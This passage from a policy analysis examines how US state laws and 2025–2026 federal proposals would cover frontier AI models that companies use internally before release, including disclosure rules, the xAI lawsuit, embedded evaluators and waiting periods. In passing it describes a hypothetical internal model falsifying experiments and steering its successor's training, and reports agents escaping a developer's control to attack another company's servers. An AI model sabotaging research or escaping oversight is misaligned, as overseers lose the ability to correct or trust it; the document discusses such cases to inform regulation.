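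A developer could compare SB 53's summaries to the children's risk reports, since an assessment of catastrophic risk is also a judgement. California would have two decent replies. First, the summaries concern what the company's own AI system might do, whereas the children's reports required companies to judge other people's speech. Second, SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" the company has made, so the company doesn't have to form a new opinion. The judges in the X case supported this second point when they suggested that a law could require platforms to disclose their existing moderation policies.

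The weakness of SB 53's duty therefore helps the state defend it in court. A law that required a company to argue every quarter that its model was safe would give officials more information but would also compel more statements of opinion. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements. For internal deployment, those facts could be model names, dates, permissions and test scores. SB 53 doesn't require its summaries to include these, so following the advice could improve oversight and also make the law easier to defend.

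### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The main court test of an AI disclosure law so far concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to Californians. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how much there was and whether it included copyrighted or personal material.

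Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law on 29 December 2025. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day, xAI published a short disclosure that it said revealed no secrets, but it argued that full compliance would reveal them.

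Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not claimed to use unique datasets or distinctive methods for cleaning them. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". OpenAI and Anthropic had already published general disclosures, which made it harder to believe that compliance had to expose anything valuable.

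xAI did better on free speech. The judge thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, because it helped people compare AI products. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since it was too early to know whether the state had demanded more than it needed. xAI appealed. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, an appeal ruling was expected later in 2026. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* describes a brief it filed in July arguing for a relaxed standard. That a free-speech organisation took California's side suggests that disclosure laws can serve free expression too.

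Some of this would also apply to a lawsuit about internal use. Like xAI, a developer could sue before the state fined it, but it would have to identify particular secrets that a summary would expose. That would be difficult under SB 53, because the developer decides how much detail to give.

The ruling on speech applies less well to the internal-use summaries, because it depends on consumers choosing between products, and nobody outside the company can choose a model that only its staff use. California would have to defend the summaries on grounds of public safety. The law might survive even strict scrutiny, since preventing mass deaths is about as strong a reason as a state can have and a confidential summary is a mild way of pursuing it. But Judge Bernal did not consider that question, and the appeal over AB 2013 can be decided without answering it.

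The Supreme Court could change the rules for everyone if it hears the Oregon drug case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. On 22 June 2026 it asked the federal government for its views on whether to do so. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, notes that the Court hears roughly 70 to 75% of the cases in which it makes such a request. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, and thinks Oregon's law "works the same harm as corporate espionage". xAI filed a brief supporting the drug companies.

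Morgan's comparison fits reports that competitors can read, but it poorly describes a summary that only a few officials may see. If the Court decided that compulsory reports to government normally need strict scrutiny, the confidential summaries would also be at risk. But so would thousands of ordinary reporting rules, which is a reason to doubt that the Court would go so far.

SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* also lists among the issues whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret. Even a ruling for Oregon on that point might not help California much, because few rules governed frontier AI until recently.

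### Research that slows down or moves away

The three associations also worried about research. They pointed out that developers try new things in new settings, where experts may disagree about what counts as a risk. A company could face a $1 million fine for what they called a paperwork error, and they wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. Meta made a broader complaint in Europe when it refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the EU's approach would throttle the development of frontier models there.

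SB 53 does not forbid any experiments, and writing a quarterly summary takes a large company little time. A more plausible danger is that the law discourages safety research in particular. The duty covers any assessment a company has made, so a company can reduce what it must report by assessing less. A candid assessment may also help someone suing the company if something later goes wrong. Confidentiality reduces this problem, since staff can write more frankly for a few officials than for the press. Requiring a minimum set of assessments would reduce it further, because a company could not shorten its report by skipping them.

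Relocation is a more serious threat for internal use than for sales, because a company loses customers when it leaves a market but only convenience when it moves internal work. Kwon and Casper note that New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A developer could avoid the act by keeping an unreleased model out of its New York office. Moving a whole research laboratory out of California would be much harder, because the researchers live there.

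In the EU, a company could invoke the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which says that scientific research shall be free of constraint. The AI Act's research exemptions reflect this principle. But the Charter allows proportionate limits for good reasons, and a duty to report leaves scientists free to choose their questions. The objection would be stronger against a rule requiring researchers to get a licence before running an experiment.

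The White House used the argument about foreign competition in its December 2025 order against state AI laws, which described a race with adversaries and said that American companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation. The argument is a good reason to avoid rules that delay research for months, if one accepts that a lead over China matters greatly for safety or security, but it is a weak objection to a short quarterly report. A foreign rival would gain more from stealing an American model than from American companies spending a few days on paperwork, so concern about China is a reason both to regulate lightly and to regulate the security of internal models.

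### How other regulators keep secrets

Kwon and Casper answer the confidentiality objection by pointing to banking, nuclear power and medicines, where regulators examine sensitive information without publishing it. Bank examiners can read loan files and internal risk reports, but federal rules keep their findings confidential, and even the bank generally may not publish the rating it receives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withholds details of how plants protect themselves against attack but publishes much of what its inspectors find about safety. Drug companies give the Food and Drug Administration their formulas and manufacturing methods, and federal law forbids the agency's staff to reveal trade secrets.

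These examples are strong evidence against the claim that officials can't examine valuable secrets without destroying their value. They also show that companies normally give officials access to their records in return for confidentiality. California's legislature copied the confidentiality of bank supervision without the examinations that accompany it.

Confidential supervision can also fail without the public noticing. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't acted forcefully enough. Customers couldn't have known what the supervisors had found. If an AI regulator learned of a dangerous internal model and did nothing, outsiders would have even fewer signs of trouble. The state could publish some facts without exposing secrets, such as how many developers filed on time and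 how often officials asked for more evidence.

Kwon and Casper admit that such a system takes work to build. It needs secure facilities, experts whom companies trust with their secrets, and rules about what those experts may take away. Banking and nuclear regulators built up their staff over decades and mostly recruit from large professions. An AI regulator would have to hire from the same small group of specialists as the companies it supervises.

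### Where research ends and use begins

A law could protect research by regulating only the work that models do inside a company. Scientists could then experiment on small models without reporting to anyone. The law's duties would apply when a company let a frontier model change its training code or start experiments on its main cluster.

This answers much of the worry about research freedom when research and internal deployment are separate, but in automated AI research they overlap. A company that uses a model to test a new training method can honestly call that research.

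Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what a system does instead of what the company calls it. A legal test could be whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with fewer safeguards than a released model. These questions address the right dangers, but regulators would mostly have to rely on the company's own answers.

They also mention a limit on how much computing power a company may use to run a new model before the duties begin. Suppose the limit were 10^23 operations and the model needed 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each token, a short fragment of text. The company could generate 500 billion tokens before reaching the limit. A thousand copies of the model, each producing 50 tokens a second, would do so in about 116 days.

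An inspector could check that limit from computing records without settling what counts as research. It would give scientists room to try a model out, and it would catch a company that relied on the model for months. But one copy of the model that spent three hours breaking into another company's servers would use only about a millionth of the limit. The limit would test how much a company relies on a model, but some duties, such as securing the weights and containing the model during tests, would have to apply from the model's first use.

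## Whether the proposals of 2025 and 2026 would close the gaps

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but since September 2025 members of both parties, a leading developer and an advocacy group have proposed federal rules. Some would let the government act only when a company releases a model, while others would start to apply before the company trains it.

The developer in the earlier example uses its model internally from April and sells it from September. To close the main gap, a proposal has to give someone outside the company information about the model before September, and the power to act on it.

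### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. Under the bill, officials would evaluate whether AI systems could "exceed human oversight or operational control". Kwon and Casper think such descriptions of risk fit internal deployment unusually well.

But the bill's enforcement powers depend on release. In the example, officials who knew about the model could ask for its code and weights in April. If the company refused, they could not enforce the request until September.

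Congress could fix most of this by penalising the refusal itself and requiring developers to tell officials which models their staff use. Reporting under the bill would still be slow, because Congress would receive updates once a year. A company that trains a new model every six months would finish two between updates.

### The Senate negotiations of September 2026

A year later, Senate leaders were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relays a Reuters report. The company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft, negotiated by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would also create a duty of care requiring developers of the most capable models to design their products with the goal of preventing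 catastrophic risks.

The duty of care could affect internal deployment, because a company makes many of its design decisions before release. After an accident, a court might ask what the developer in the example did to contain its model in April. But the reported power to block a model applies to its release, so the government could not use that power to stop the model from working on its successor.

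The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. If the final bill covered only those threats, it would not apply to a model that sabotages research unless the sabotage contributed to one of them.

Four other senators, Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, presented a bipartisan transparency bill on 24 September. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The FTC now relies mainly on general rules against deceptive and unfair practices, so a specific disclosure duty would make enforcement easier. The bill would be useful for internal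 deployment only if it required companies to disclose facts about unreleased models. Otherwise it would largely repeat the transparency reports that California already requires.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. A company spokesperson confirmed in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* that the draft was based on Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June.

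According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The research company that raised $3 billion and sold nothing would therefore have the full duties in any year it spent more than $1 billion on research, whereas it escapes most of them under the state laws.

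The lower compute threshold would also help keep models covered as training takes less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would still take more than 10^25 for about 25 months. Anthropic also proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing compute thresholds with capability thresholds.

HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, objects that today's frontier models take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold. This would be a serious problem if the threshold applied alone, but the framework also has a revenue or spending test, and a start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations would be exempt unless it met that test too. The objection has more force for the less capable models of large companies.

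According to Baker Botts, covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. The June framework would also require a risk report at least every six months. In the example, a company with reports due in January and July could wait until July to describe the internal model, nearly four months after staff began using it.

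The outside evaluators are a bigger improvement on state law. They would register with the Department of Commerce and regularly review each developer and its models. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it to the department. California's adviser, by contrast, has to work from the company's own summary.

The government's power to act on such a report would be narrow. It could stop the release or use of a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and the draft would bar all other federal agencies from suspending it themselves.

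The word "use" suggests that a judge could halt internal deployment too, but no agency could do so on its own authority. If an evaluator discovered that an internal model had falsified experiments and steered its successor's training, the Department of Commerce would struggle to prove a near-term risk of mass casualties, even though this could be very dangerous later. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing in four areas, including automated research that could accelerate the other risks. The October draft does not list automated research among the dangers that would justify a halt.

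A high bar protects companies from arbitrary decisions. Anthropic had already withdrawn its model Fable from all users in June because of sudden export controls, so it has reason to want a judge involved. But Congress could let companies appeal to a court quickly without making the government prove an imminent catastrophe first.

### Disclosing how AI builds AI

On 26 October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that addresses automated research more directly. DiMolfetta reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) that companies would have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The federal government would see more of this work while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

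Anthropic voluntarily estimated that Claude leads 26% of its research, but no existing American law requires companies to report such a figure. If they had to report it using the same definitions, officials could compare companies and notice a trend.

An outside review by METR in November showed that investigators can collect useful evidence of this kind. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to AI. That is better evidence of acceleration than the share of code that models write, though it concerns one company and one kind of task. Anthropic also invited the review, and a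 less cooperative company could decline to do so.

Disclosure would let legislators see whether stronger rules were becoming necessary and would hinder research only slightly, though it wouldn't stop a model or slow it down.

### Amodei's outline of 30 November

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went much further than the company's October draft. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* offers "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five principles, covering risk assessment, outside tests, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a link between a model's capabilities and its safeguards. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he is convinced that developers must slow down enough to keep the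 technology safe.

Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that these assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security. In the example, the company would have to complete one assessment before training began and another before April. Before training, it couldn't test the model, but it could check whether its security and monitoring were good enough for the model it expected.

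Government agencies or licensed organisations would then run compulsory tests. According to HotAir's hostile but detailed summary of the principles, the tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. Testers would also try to gain access to the company's weights and research secrets. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could use a defined administrative process to block internal training or deployment as well as commercial release.

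Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, an arrangement Amodei compares to bank supervision. The evaluators could be government staff or come from licensed private organisations. In April, they could check whether the model's actual permissions matched the company's assessment.

The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which the company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. There would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security work. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

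Under the last principle, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements for each. Amodei suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that Maldonado also wanted to define frontier models. The agency could block a model that crossed a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if it posed no imminent danger. He prefers this approach to a cap on computing power.

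| | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping a model | Near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk, or capabilities that outrun safeguards |
| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Department of Commerce's request | A government agency |
| What the government can stop | Release or use | Release, training or internal deployment |
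| State laws | Federal law overrides some of them | States largely free to adopt stronger rules |

If Congress enacted the whole outline, it would cover internal deployment better than any of the bills described so far. But "significantly more capable" could cause the same problem as "extensively" does in California, unless an agency defined it or the evaluators made the final decision.

### What a waiting period would achieve

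If training ended on 31 March, a 60-day wait would keep the model out of capability research until 30 May, and a 90-day wait until 29 June. Either wait would give testers at least twice the roughly four weeks that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the example, that would delay the model until 14 April. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Still, two weeks is a short time to find problems like those that appeared in OpenAI's long-running model only once staff were using it.

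A waiting period slows research less than its length suggests. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the rule in a model that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses to simulate AI progress. In the simulation, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived about 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

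The effect is small because the company keeps using its previous model during the wait. Suppose the older model doubles the pace of research and the new one would make it 2.4 times as fast. In 60 days the company does work that would take 120 days unaided, instead of 144. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 24 days' worth in ten days. These numbers are invented, and the 126 days also depend on an uncertain forecast, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact figures.

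That objection is strong if the aim is to delay superintelligence, but it matters less if the aim is to inspect each model before it can affect its successor, because testers would still get their 60 days. Those days would be most useful if someone could block a model that failed the tests.

A regulator would also need to know when the wait began. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The auditor could later check whether the version in use by staff matched a registered fingerprint. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version to respond to a specific incident.

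Under this plan, the developer could keep training the model during the wait. The post argues that blocking further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. A developer that never sent a hash could still break the rule unnoticed, so the auditor would need access to the computers that run the models.

The exception for safety work could also weaken a waiting period. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its training environments and data to make its models better aligned. A new model could help with that work, but the same changes might also make the next model more capable. An evaluator would have to decide case by case which work was really about safety.

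A stricter version of the idea comes from the AI Futures Project. As annawang's post describes it, only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could do or assist AI research. The model in the example could not start this work until the end of December, after customers had been using it for more than three months, which would reverse the usual order of internal and external deployment. The rule would also be far more costly for companies and might be harder to enforce once many customers had access to the model.

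### The proposal to ban superintelligence

Common Dreams reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

A rule about development applies whether or not a company releases its model, so developing a superintelligence only for internal use would be illegal. The pause could also have stopped the developer in the example from training its model. But a pause on development wouldn't necessarily stop staff from using existing models, and Congress would have to decide whether using a model to improve the company's software counts as development.

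The ban would also require a workable definition of superintelligence. AI already does better than people in many fields, so outperforming them in one field can't be enough to qualify. Casar has also described the aim as banning AI "too powerful for humans to control", which is a different test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped OpenAI's control without being superintelligent, while a more capable system might remain under control.

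Inspectors would have to find violations inside companies' own computing clusters. A total ban is simpler than capability thresholds, but it is no easier to enforce if nobody can see what a company is training.

Opponents say that American restrictions would let China overtake the United States. HotAir points out that Chinese companies released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and that one of these models came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This reply is less convincing if Chinese developers can keep improving without American work, because the United States would then lose more of its lead during a domestic pause.

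### A company that writes its own rules

Critics who want stronger rules doubt that Anthropic will support what Amodei describes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the November outline "a very good essay", according to Common Dreams, but said that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would do none of what it proposed. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong legislation. As a test, he suggested that someone write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

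The October draft gives Bullock good reason to be suspicious. He goes too far when he says that everything about Anthropic's past lobbying fits a wish to escape oversight, since the company backed the California, New York and Illinois laws, though those laws require much less than the outline would. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of the outline as possible one of his top priorities as chief executive.

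Other critics object to the outline itself. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that none of Amodei's proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators can't approve models one by one when nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. A company could then continue dangerous work with official approval.

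Critics who want less regulation also distrust the regulator, but for a different reason. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about the officials who could stop it. He also argued that the largest companies would end up writing the rules.

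HotAir makes the related charge that most people qualified to work as evaluators come from an AI safety movement with close ties to Anthropic. The article does not show that Anthropic controls what these evaluators conclude. Still, a regulator that licensed them would have to check for financial and personal conflicts of interest.

Anthropic could benefit commercially from rules like these. It already works with embedded evaluators and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, so a law would impose similar burdens on rivals that had avoided them. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day the outline appeared, 11 days after the company's stock market debut. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise is not evidence that investors expected the proposal to hurt the company.

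None of this makes the proposal wrong. A rule that binds every leading company would also bind Anthropic and remove the fear of falling behind that weakens voluntary pledges. Legislators should worry most about terms that favour the company that drafted them, such as the October draft's very high threshold for a government-ordered halt.

### What federal override would remove

The effect of a federal law would also depend on which state laws it overrode. According to Stan, the Senate draft would override state AI laws. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's October draft would override some of them, on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

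Those categories probably include the internal-use summaries, the Illinois audits and the duty to report critical safety incidents. Under Anthropic's June framework, companies would report on risk every six months instead of every three, and would have 15 days to report an incident instead of the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. In exchange, independent evaluators would examine the models themselves. For internal deployment this might be a good trade, because someone outside the company could check its claims.

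A federal law that regulated only releases but overrode state laws would be much worse than no federal law, because it would remove the few American duties that mention internal use without replacing them.

Supporters of a single national standard have a reasonable case, because California, New York and Illinois have slightly different deadlines and definitions, and a federal agency is better placed than a state emergency office to judge threats to national security. But states can correct their laws while Congress is deadlocked. California is already considering a wider definition of reportable incidents, which a broad federal override of state law could make useless.

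Amodei's outline would avoid most of this problem. Federal law would set a minimum and leave states largely free to adopt stricter rules. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies would also remain liable for harm they cause, even if they followed the new safety rules. If an internal model broke into a supplier's server, the supplier could therefore still sue for negligence.

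### Prospects at the end of 2026

Federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but that could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. The pending bills will lapse on 3 January unless the current Congress passes them first.

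| Proposal | Who is covered | What triggers the duty or sanction | What it demands | Who can check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers of advanced AI systems | Sanctions only after external release | Cooperation with federal evaluations | Federal officials, if they know whom to ask | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Developers of the most capable models | Design for the duty of care, release for a government block | Design aimed at preventing catastrophe | In dispute among the negotiators | Under negotiation in September, with no published text then |
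| Coons–Britt–Schatz–Lankford bill | Certain AI companies | Depends on the disclosures required | Disclosure | Federal Trade Commission | Presented in September 2026, not enacted |
| Anthropic's draft | Large developers, by compute plus revenue or research spending | Being a covered developer; a halt needs a near-term catastrophic risk | Tests, safety plans and reports | Registered evaluators and the Department of Commerce | Private draft |
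| Americans for Responsible Innovation framework | AI companies | Using AI to develop new models | Disclosure of that use | Federal government | Policy proposal |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier companies | Training or internal deployment | Risk assessment, testing and a 60- to 90-day wait | Embedded evaluators and a federal agency | Outline, not a bill |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Developers of advanced AI | Development | A pause, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Would need inspectors inside companies | Introduced in September 2026, not enacted |
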